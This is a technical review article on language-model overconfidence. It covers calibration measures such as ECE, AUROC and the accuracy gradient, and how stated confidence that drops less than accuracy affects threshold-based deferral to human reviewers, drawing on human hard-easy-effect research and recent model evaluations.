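# Machine overconfidence at low certainty and what it means for deferral

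## Confidence, calibration and the decision to defer

A language model can estimate the chance that each of its answers is right. In many systems, the machine acts on the answers with high estimates, and a person or another system handles the rest. A model is overconfident when its average estimate is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

An insurer might use a language model to read claims and propose decisions, each with a confidence percentage, and send any proposal below 80% to a member of staff. If the model almost never reports less than 80%, staff see almost none of the claims, and bad proposals go through with the good ones. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studied rules of this form with eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median confidence was between 80% and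 100% for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models reported 95% or more on over 87% of their readable answers, a clustering at the top of the scale known as saturation.

Do language models overstate their chance of being right by the widest margin when their confidence is lowest or the task is hardest? If so, when does that break a system that uses confidence to choose which cases to hand over?

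The answers a model is least sure of, going by its own reports, are those to which it assigns the lowest confidence. These can differ from its answers to the hardest questions. It usually gets those questions wrong and so has the least reason to be sure, but it may still report 95% confidence on every one of them.

### Four kinds of confidence signal

A confidence signal is any number used to estimate the chance that an answer is right. The easiest to get is *stated confidence*, the probability that a model gives, in digits or words, when asked. Shen prompted for an option letter and a whole number, so "B, 90" counted as a confidence of 0.9. This method needs only a text interface, which is often all that an AI company's customers have. The numbers follow human habits of expressing confidence. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), they were multiples of five, mostly between 80%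 and 100%.

*Token probability* is the probability a language model computes for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the option letter is enough. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Fastino Labs that produces only such probabilities. In the paper's worked example, a complaint about a damaged parcel, the model should return 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information.

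*Agreement between samples* requires asking a model the same question several times. If four of five replies are "Canberra", the signal is 0.8. Five runs allow only a few possible values. This is one reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies both agreement and stated confidence, judges them by how well they rank answers and ignores their numerical values.

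The remaining kind is a *reading of internal activations*, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer will turn out right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies probes to models that forecast events.

These signals can disagree about the same answer. Ni et al. (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that confidence from token probabilities was much lower than stated confidence in every model they tested, and that it better matched whether the answer was right. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* reports that token probability was a poor predictor of stated confidence in the small models it covers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026),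 however, cite work in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability. A finding about one signal therefore needs a separate test before it can be applied to another.

A confidence signal may not behave like a probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected a confidence score for each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Since the options exclude one another, the four scores should add up to 100%. Their total, averaged across models, exceeded 100% under every method of eliciting confidence.

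### Calibration and the direction of error

A signal is calibrated if its numbers match the frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for every value *p*,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of *p*, so researchers sort answers by confidence into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it if the model is overconfident, and above it if the model is underconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. If a model seldom reports low confidence, the points at the low end may be based on very few answers.

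The *confidence gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy over a set of answers, so a positive gap means overconfidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 automatically generated reasoning questions to five models released between 2022 and 2024. GPT-3.5's mean reported confidence was 0.94, but it got 35% right, a gap of +0.59. OpenAI's o1 had nearly the same mean confidence, 0.95, but got 73% right, which gave it a smaller gap of +0.22.

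Models' confidence often exceeds their accuracy by a wide margin, but some current models are only slightly overconfident, or are underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests whether models can name the author of a text. Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident on this task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a mean confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%. GLiDE's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points.

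The usual summary of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. With *N* answers in total and *n*<sub>b</sub> of them in bin *b*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The absolute value removes the sign, so the result does not reveal whether a model was too sure or not sure enough. The averaging removes the location as well. Suppose three invented models each give half their answers at 90% confidence and half at 50%:

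| Model | Right, of answers at 90% | Right, of answers at 50% | ECE | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| C | 90% | 70% | 0.10 | −0.10 |

All three models have the same ECE. The overall confidence gap separates C, which is underconfident, from the others, but it cannot separate A from B. Model A is overconfident only at low confidence, and model B only at high confidence, so telling them apart requires measuring the gap at each confidence level.

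ECE and the overall gap together give a little more information than either does alone. ECE can never be smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal only when all the bins that err do so in the same direction. In the comparison that Allahyar and colleagues report, a rival model called Jeffan-31B has an ECE of 4.7% and a gap of +4.7 points, so to the precision given it was not underconfident in any bin. Another, FlexDM, has an ECE of 4.4% and a gap of +3.5 points, so it must have been underconfident in some bins, though overconfidence in others outweighed this.

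### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

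Ten invented answers, six of them right, show how far calibration and discrimination can come apart:

| Answer | Outcome | Constant forecast | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.93 |
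| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The constant forecast gives every answer a score of 0.60, the base rate of right answers, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so it can't help in choosing which answers to check. The inflated score averages 0.955 against an accuracy of 0.60, so its confidence gap and ECE are both 0.355. But its AUROC is 1, because the right answer has the higher score in all 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

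Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant of 0.6 to make the point, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) confirms it in a simulation. In that simulation, a signal based only on each question's difficulty, and not on the answer, also reached a perfect ECE, with an AUROC of 0.83. Ignoring the answer is a minor flaw for deferral, since much of the purpose is to hand over the hard questions, but it would be a serious one for a system that has to choose between two answers to the same question.

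Real models show a milder form of the split. In Shen's tests, Google's Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.509. Its confidence roughly matched its accuracy but was nearly useless for identifying its errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model's ECE was much worse (0.262), but its AUROC was better (0.640).

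### Abstention, deferral and selective prediction

*Abstention* means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes the case. *Deferral* means passing the case on instead of acting on the model's answer. The recipient may be a human expert or a stronger model (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*). A model can abstain by choosing an "I don't know" option, but the system around the model imposes the insurer's rule after the model has answered.

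*Selective prediction* is the policy of answering only the cases whose confidence clears a threshold, τ. Two numbers describe how it performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{answers with confidence} \ge \tau}.$$

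Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the signal discriminates between right and wrong answers, also lowers risk. GLiDE gets 81.5% right when it answers everything. At a threshold of 0.8, it answers 67.9% of cases and gets 95.0% of those right, a selective risk of 5%. It would also have answered about 53% of the deferred cases correctly. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with a deferral.

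At an 80% threshold, invented model A answers half its cases with a risk of 10% and model B answers half with a risk of 30%, although their ECE and overall confidence gap are identical. For the ten answers in the second table, the insurer's rule fails on the inflated score in the way described at the start, because every answer passes and 40% are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 fixes this, since the model then answers six cases and makes no errors. No threshold fixes the constant forecast, because any threshold up to 0.60 lets all ten answers through and any higher one defers them all.

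In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) require only that a confidence signal rank answers coherently, not that its values be true probabilities. The user must then set the threshold using labelled data, meaning past cases where the right answer is known. The alternative is *recalibration*, which uses labelled data to fit a correction from reported confidence to observed accuracy. Shen proves that a strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC and every available pairing of coverage and risk unchanged. Such a correction never alters the order of the answers, so for any group that a threshold selects after the correction, another threshold would have selected the same group before it. The correction does make the threshold easier to interpret, because a confidence of 0.8 now corresponds to an observed success rate. A correction that merges neighbouring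 values can do harm, because it leaves fewer places to put a threshold. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the data, reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

When discrimination is weak, reducing errors by abstention therefore means withholding many right answers, and recalibration cannot reduce that loss. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

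AUROC alone does not determine the trade-off between deferrals and errors, because it averages over the whole ranking. Suppose a model ranks ten answers by confidence, with one wrong answer at the top, then six right and three wrong. The AUROC is 0.75, and no threshold brings the selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, below one in seven. A list with three right answers at the top, then two wrong, three right and two wrong also has an AUROC of 0.75, but it lets the model answer three cases without error. If the model must answer seven cases, however, the first list is better, with one error instead of two.

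## How accuracy falls as stated confidence falls

The most direct evidence that overconfidence grows as confidence falls comes from a reasoning test that Sun and colleagues gave to five models. They wanted questions that a model could not answer from memory, so they used a program that applied rules of logic to derive new facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. For example, if Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is located in Japan, then Murakami is located in Japan. The researchers checked the relations by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o phrase each derived fact as a question beginning "Is it true that". The 10,000 yes/no questions are split equally among ten subjects, including history, health and mathematics.

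Each model had to answer yes or no even if unsure, explain its reasoning, and then estimate the probability, in percent, that its answer was correct. More than 500 people, recruited online, each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000. Their bonus scheme paid best for honest reports of confidence.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap (points) | Accuracy gradient | Fitted accuracy at 100% confidence |
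|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 | 1.36 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 | 2.57 | 80% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 | 2.77 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | +23 | 1.46 | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 61% | 94% | +33 | 0.67 | 65% |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 | 0.52 | 81% |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. Mean confidence was a very poor guide to how good a model was, since it was almost the same for four of the five models. The last two columns instead show how accuracy varied among a single model's answers.

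For each model, Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line through its answers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 - \beta_1\,(1 - \text{confidence}).$$

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy at full confidence, and β<sub>1</sub> is the *accuracy gradient*, the number of points by which accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. Both equal 1 for a calibrated model. The confidence gap at each level is then

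$$\text{gap} = (1 - \beta_0) + (\beta_1 - 1)(1 - \text{confidence}).$$

The first term is the overconfidence that remains when the model reports 100%. As confidence falls, the second term increases the gap if the gradient is above 1 and reduces it if the gradient is below 1. Four of the five models had gradients above 1. The table below shows the calculations for GPT-4o and for people.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4o, fitted accuracy | GPT-4o, gap | People, fitted accuracy | People, gap |
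|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +20 | 81% | +19 |
| 95% | 67% | +28 | 78% | +17 |
| 90% | 54% | +36 | 76% | +14 |

When they were certain, GPT-4o and the human participants were overconfident by about the same amount. As stated confidence fell, GPT-4o's overconfidence nearly doubled over ten points, while people's shrank to zero at about 60% confidence and then became underconfidence. People who put their chances at 50% were right 54% of the time. Sun and colleagues interpret the contrast as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of those who know least to overrate themselves most.

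### What a steep gradient says about the signal

A model's low stated confidence can still be useful even when the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as confidence falls. When GPT-4o reported 90% confidence instead of 100%, its chance of being right was 26 points lower. This pattern, in which confidence changes less than the true chance of success, is called *compression*. Anyone who took GPT-4o's 90% at face value would be badly misled, but someone who knew how its accuracy varied with its stated confidence could read 95% as 67% and 90% as 54%, and set a threshold accordingly.

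A model with a gradient of zero would be equally accurate at every level of confidence. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy would shrink point for point as confidence fell, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which cases to hand over. Llama 3.2 came closest to this. Its gap fell from 35 points at full confidence to 32 at 90%, and the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was only 0.09, against 0.27 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 would look better than GPT-4o if the two were judged only by where the gap is widest.

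The gradient also depends on how much of the scale a respondent uses. On the 2,000 questions that people answered, the standard deviation of confidence was about 20 points for people and under 6 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gradient on those questions was 2.65, so a rise of one standard deviation in confidence corresponded to a rise of about 15 points in its accuracy, compared with about 11 points in people's. GPT-4o's confidence was therefore slightly more informative about which answers were right, although people's confidence was much closer to their actual accuracy on average. Pooling may explain part of GPT-4o's advantage, because the human data combine hundreds of people who use the scale differently, which flattens the gradient.

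### How far down the line can be trusted

Almost all of the models' answers were given with high confidence. The best indication of this comes from a second experiment, in which Sun and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. The model's confidence was above 90% in about 63% of the observations and at 80% or below in only about 5%. (For a control group that saw no model answers, these figures use the average confidence of the three models.) The fitted lines are therefore based mostly on answers given with confidence above 80%.

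At lower stated confidence, the lines give strange results. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's line implies an accuracy of 29% and o1's implies 31%, so on yes/no questions a person could do much better than either model by reversing every such answer. GPT-4o's line falls below 50%, the accuracy of a coin flip, once confidence drops below 88%, and it reaches zero at 69%.

Accuracy cannot keep falling this steeply all the way down the confidence scale. It cannot be negative, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can never exceed the confidence itself. A model that reports 20% confidence, for example, is overconfident by at most 20 points. A gap that widens as confidence falls must therefore eventually narrow. The finding applies to the upper part of the scale, where nearly all of these models' answers fall, and "low confidence" in this experiment mostly means 80% to 90%.

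In the second experiment, the models' answers were right 77–80% of the time when confidence was above 90%, and 50–52% of the time when it was 90% or lower. This comparison is cruder than the lines but doesn't depend on them. It confirms that accuracy drops sharply near the top of the scale. But the less confident answers, taken together, were about as accurate as guessing, which doesn't support the much worse than chance accuracy that the lines imply at 80% confidence.

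Accuracy below chance is possible, since GPT-3.5 got only 35% of all the questions right. But such a low score could also mean that some questions were ambiguous or that some of the answers derived by the program were wrong. Before giving the 2,000 questions to people, the researchers checked by hand that each was unambiguous. On this cleaner set, o1's accuracy was 81% instead of 73%, and its gap was 15 points instead of 22. GPT-4o's accuracy was 68% instead of 63%. The gradients changed little, from 2.77 to 2.61 for o1 and from 2.57 to 2.65 for GPT-4o. Poor questions probably made these models look more overconfident than they were, but don't seem to explain the steep gradients.

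The result is more sensitive to how the researchers measured confidence. The models also gave separate probabilities that their facts and their reasoning were right. Multiplying the two gives a second estimate of confidence, which was lower on average and more spread out than the direct one. With this second estimate, the gradients fell to 1.54 for GPT-4o, 1.64 for o1, 0.90 for Llama 3.1, 0.59 for Llama 3.2 and 0.30 for GPT-3.5. Only GPT-4o and o1 still had a gap that widened as confidence fell.

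Another reason for caution is that confidence explained little of the variation in whether an answer was right. The share explained (R²) was 8% for Llama 3.1, 7% for GPT-4o and o1, and 1% for the other two models. People's confidence explained 5%. Even an ideal probability would leave much of the variation unexplained, because any single answer is either right or wrong and a probability cannot predict which. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100% would explain only 11%. The low R² is therefore compatible with accuracy falling as confidence falls, but it does mean that many right and wrong answers had the same confidence.

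In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate a person's age at death and to give the probability that the estimate was within a certain number of years. Actuarial tables supply the true probability, which avoids the noise of single outcomes. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models' stated probabilities tracked real differences in their chance of success far more closely than an R² of 7% might suggest, at least on a task where those differences are easy to see.

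### The same models on exam questions

The clearest contrary conclusion is in *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), which describes models' confidence ratings as well calibrated. Twenty models, including GPT-4o and o1, answered 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams under three different prompts, for a total of 270,900 answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Answers at the two highest levels of confidence were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

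Much of this agrees with Sun and colleagues. A steady fall in accuracy shows that the gradient is positive, but not whether it is 1 or 2.5. A rating from 0 to 10 is also not quite a probability, so it is unclear what accuracy a 7 should correspond to. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. If the calibration curves pool the models and the stronger ones gave higher ratings, accuracy would fall with confidence even if no model could tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

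The remaining disagreement may come from the questions. The exams are public and some date from 1981, so many of their questions may have been in the models' training data, and high confidence in a memorised answer is justified. Sun and colleagues designed their questions to rule out memorised answers. The exams were also easier for these models. o1 answered 93% of the exam questions correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence at any confidence level.

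### Whether current models show the pattern

The five models in the original experiment are now old. The nearest match for current models is a small test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Agents built on six companies' models searched a folder of financial documents to answer 41 questions, attempting each one three times. "Clean" folders held only the relevant documents, while "buried" folders also held many irrelevant ones. On clean folders, Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when it reported confidence of 90% or more, but it was right only 65% of the time when it reported 80–89%.

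The relationship between stated confidence and accuracy was different on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then tried to prove or disprove it. After an audit removed 13 conjectures, the model had settled 9 of the remaining 87 (10%), compared with a mean forecast of 62%.

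| Model and task | Confidence band | Cases | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, clean folders | 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% | −0.3 |
| | 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% | +21.2 |
| Fable 5, buried evidence | 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | +4.6 |
| | 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | +45.0 |
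| | 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | +54.8 |
| | 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | +56.8 |
| | 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | +47.7 |

Between Fable 5's top two bands, accuracy fell about three points for every one-point drop in confidence, a gradient at least as steep as o1's, but the evidence is thin. If the 20 answers in the clean 80–89% band were independent, a 95% interval for their accuracy would run from 43% to 82%, but each question appears up to three times, so they are not. Sánchez also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong and that two of the questions were defective. If Fable 5 was less sure of those questions, some of the drop is an artefact. Accuracy also did not keep falling at lower confidence, since nine of Fable 5's ten answers at 60–79%, counting both conditions, were right.

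OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers on the clean folders, so these answers can't be used to measure how its accuracy changes as confidence falls. Its mean stated confidence was 98.5%, and 83% of the answers were correct.

On the conjectures, stated confidence exceeded the success rate by a roughly constant 50 points, so subtracting 50 points from every forecast would have made them roughly right. Between the lowest band and the 80–89% band, confidence rose by 30 points and the success rate by 33, a gradient of about 1.1. The forecasts also ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The upper bands contain few forecasts, and the only forecast of 90%, not shown in the table, failed. The model had also excluded anything it rated below 50%. The forecasts were made before any work began, so they may behave differently from confidence in a finished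 answer.

When a model uses the whole scale, the gap between confidence and accuracy can widen and then close as confidence falls. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Its forecasts at 93% came true 70% of the time, a gap of 23 points, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time, a gap of 31. Below 50% the model was nearly calibrated, although a straight line through those two points would put accuracy at about 1% when confidence was 45%. Someone who had seen only the more confident forecasts would have drawn the same kind of line as GPT-4o's and been wrong about the low end.

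Several of the latest models are not overconfident when their stated confidence is low. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answered questions about changes in land use from four decades of satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 79% of its low-confidence runs, which made up 37% of the total. Its mean confidence was only 72% on the runs it got right, so it must have been underconfident in the low group. The same reasoning applies to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was right in 78% of its low-confidence runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were right in 82% and 72% of theirs, although these were a much smaller share of their runs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had almost no low-confidence runs to examine, because it reported at least 90% confidence in 89% of its runs. It was right in 85% of those.

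The authorship test in *Frontier models need only one text* has more data at low confidence, because naming the author of a text is so hard that models gave most answers with little confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 stated 25% or more for only 18% of its answers, and 76% of these were right. Since its overall accuracy was 17%, this implies that about 4% of its answers below 25% confidence were right. A person who checked only those answers would have reviewed most of the errors and very few right answers.

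Differences between models can be just as large within one test. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 followed its stated confidence closely at all levels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence, which clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best-calibrated models tended to report 25% on these but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident where they were least sure. The prompt may have helped, since it told the models that 25 meant a random guess among the four options.

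A gradient measured on one task may not hold for the same model on another. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to the ages of their writers. For five of them, including GPT-4o, confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong. GPT-4o's gradient was 2.57 on Sun and colleagues' questions but flat or reversed on Lee's task. Lee used only three texts, chosen because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

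All these comparisons sort answers by the model's stated confidence, which can fail to reflect some of its uncertainty. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers. Mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token-based figure. In the worst cases, accuracy was low and the probability of the first token was spread over several options, yet the model stated high confidence. These answers are uncertain by the token measure, but a threshold on stated confidence would accept them along with the most reliable ones.

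## How overconfidence grows with difficulty

Researchers can also sort questions by difficulty and calculate the confidence gap at each level. The result can differ from sorting by stated confidence. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, and gets 85% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right. Its gap grows from 5 points on the easy questions to 60 on the hard ones, so its overconfidence increases with difficulty. But because it gives no low-confidence answers, sorting by stated confidence can't show a wider gap at low confidence.

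### The hard-easy effect in people

People's overconfidence grows with difficulty, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In the classic 1977 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two options. People were overconfident on questions where accuracy was below about 75% and underconfident on easier ones, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000).

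*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports results for 50 graduate students in psychology. The students who knew least got 34% of the hard questions right, with a mean confidence of 68%. On the easy questions, the same students got 85% right, with a mean confidence of 82%. Their confidence fell as the questions got harder, but by much less than their accuracy did. Across 16 of the researchers' experiments, mean confidence ranged from 65% to 86%, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%.

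Part of this pattern can come from luck. Someone who has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and always reports 70% confidence, will sometimes score five on a ten-question test and sometimes nine. If a researcher measures difficulty by the score, the test with a five looks hard and shows 20 points of overconfidence, while the test with a nine looks easy and shows 20 points of underconfidence. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that the pattern appears whenever mean confidence rises by less than one point for each point of observed accuracy. Almost any realistic person meets this condition, even one who is perfectly calibrated on every question.

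Merkle's calculation assumes that all the tests draw on the same pool of questions and so differ in difficulty only by chance. The objection is therefore strongest for short tests. For the person above, chance typically moves the score by about 14 percentage points on a ten-question test, but by only 1.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues ran a check that largely avoids the problem. They built a hard test and an easy test from questions they had already used, gave them to two new groups, and found nearly the same calibration as before.

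Juslin and colleagues point to the ends of the confidence scale as a further cause. With two options, confidence runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets every answer right cannot be overconfident, and someone who gets half of them right cannot be underconfident. Random errors in reporting can only lower a confidence of 100% and raise a confidence of 50%. When the researchers corrected for these scale effects and for luck in the scores, the hard-easy effect almost vanished from the studies they reviewed.

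For psychologists, this weakens the case that people are biased in how they think about hard questions. It matters less to someone who has to act on the reported numbers, because random reporting errors make those numbers misleading with or without a bias. Luck in the scores, however, disappears when there are enough questions.

The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory that specifies when the hard-easy effect should appear, disappear or reverse. For example, people will look overconfident on a set with an unusual number of trick questions, because the clues that usually lead them to the right answer lead them to a wrong one. A benchmark can make language models look overconfident in the same way if its makers selected questions that earlier models got wrong.

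### Noise and compression

Random error can make the same judgments look underconfident or overconfident, depending on how they are sorted. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies of human judgment. People looked underconfident when the judgments were sorted by the true probability of the event, but overconfident when they were sorted by stated probability. The researchers reproduced both results with a model in which each person has a true judgment and reports it with random error.

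When someone's confidence ratings contain random error, some answers are rated at 95% only because the error pushed the rating up. Fewer than 95% of all the answers with that rating will therefore be right, and the person looks overconfident. But if we look instead at the answers with a true 95% chance of being right, error can lower their ratings a lot and raise them by at most five points. Their average rating is therefore below 95%, which makes the same person look underconfident.

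Compression has a different effect. Let *p* be the true chance that an answer is right and *c* the confidence in it, with

$$c = a + bp + \text{noise}.$$

The constant *a* raises or lowers all reports equally. The slope *b* is how many points confidence rises, on average, when the true chance rises by one point, so a signal is compressed if *b* is below 1. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to *p*.

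If we sort by difficulty, the noise averages out, and the gap among questions with true chance *p* is

$$\text{gap} = a - (1-b)\,p.$$

The gap grows as questions get harder whenever *b* is below 1.

If we sort by confidence, the noise does not average out, because the answers with high confidence include many that noise has pushed up. The accuracy gradient is the covariance of correctness and confidence divided by the variance of confidence. Writing *V* for the variance of the true chances and *s*² for the variance of the noise, we get

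$$\text{accuracy gradient} = \frac{bV}{b^2V + s^2}.$$

For the gap to widen as confidence falls, the gradient must exceed 1, which requires

$$b(1-b)V > s^2.$$

With no compression, *b* is 1 and the left side is zero, so noise alone cannot widen the gap. Compression can widen it, but only if the standard deviation of the noise is less than half that of the true chances, because *b*(1 − *b*) is never more than a quarter.

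The table applies these formulas to three invented signals. The true chances average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and mean confidence is also 60%. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Signal | Slope *b* | Noise (standard deviation) | Gap at 40% true chance | Gap at 80% true chance | Accuracy gradient | Gap at 50% confidence | Gap at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
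| Noisy | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | +5 |
| Compressed | 0.5 | 5 | +10 | −10 | 1.6 | +6 | −6 |
| Noisy and compressed | 0.5 | 20 | +10 | −10 | 0.4 | −6 | +6 |

The noisy, compressed signal is overconfident on hard questions but underconfident in its low-confidence answers. A larger *a* would raise all the gaps without changing the gradients. A hard-easy effect is therefore not evidence that a model is most overconfident when it reports the least confidence.

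The reverse inference, from the gradient to *b*, is safer. Multiplying the gradient by *b* gives *r*², the squared correlation between confidence and true chance. Since *r*² cannot exceed 1, *b* cannot exceed 1 divided by the gradient. GPT-4o's gradient of 2.57 on Sun and colleagues' questions therefore implies that its confidence rose by at most 0.39 points for each point of true chance. The bound still holds when noise near the ends of the scale pushes reports inwards, which lowers *b*.

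Noise also makes accuracy at a given confidence level depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a system moves to a set of questions where its true chance of being right averages 20 points lower, with the same spread. Answers at any given confidence will then be right 16 points less often with the noisy, compressed signal, but only 4 points less often with the compressed signal. A threshold chosen on easy questions can therefore let through far more errors on hard ones, more because of noise than compression.

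### A test with known probabilities

In LifeEval, a test designed by Michael and colleagues, models guess a person's age at death, and actuarial tables give the true chance that each guess will succeed. The 808 questions vary the person's sex, the person's current age, and how close the guess must be (within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years). The researchers define a question's difficulty as one minus the chance of success for the best possible guess.

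This design rules out several problems in the human studies. Luck cannot make a question look hard, because the researchers score each guess by its probability. The hard and easy questions also have the same subject and wording and differ only in their numbers.

On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 25 points. On the easiest, where the guess had to be within 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 12 points. Mean confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the true probability rose by 82, a slope of about 0.56.

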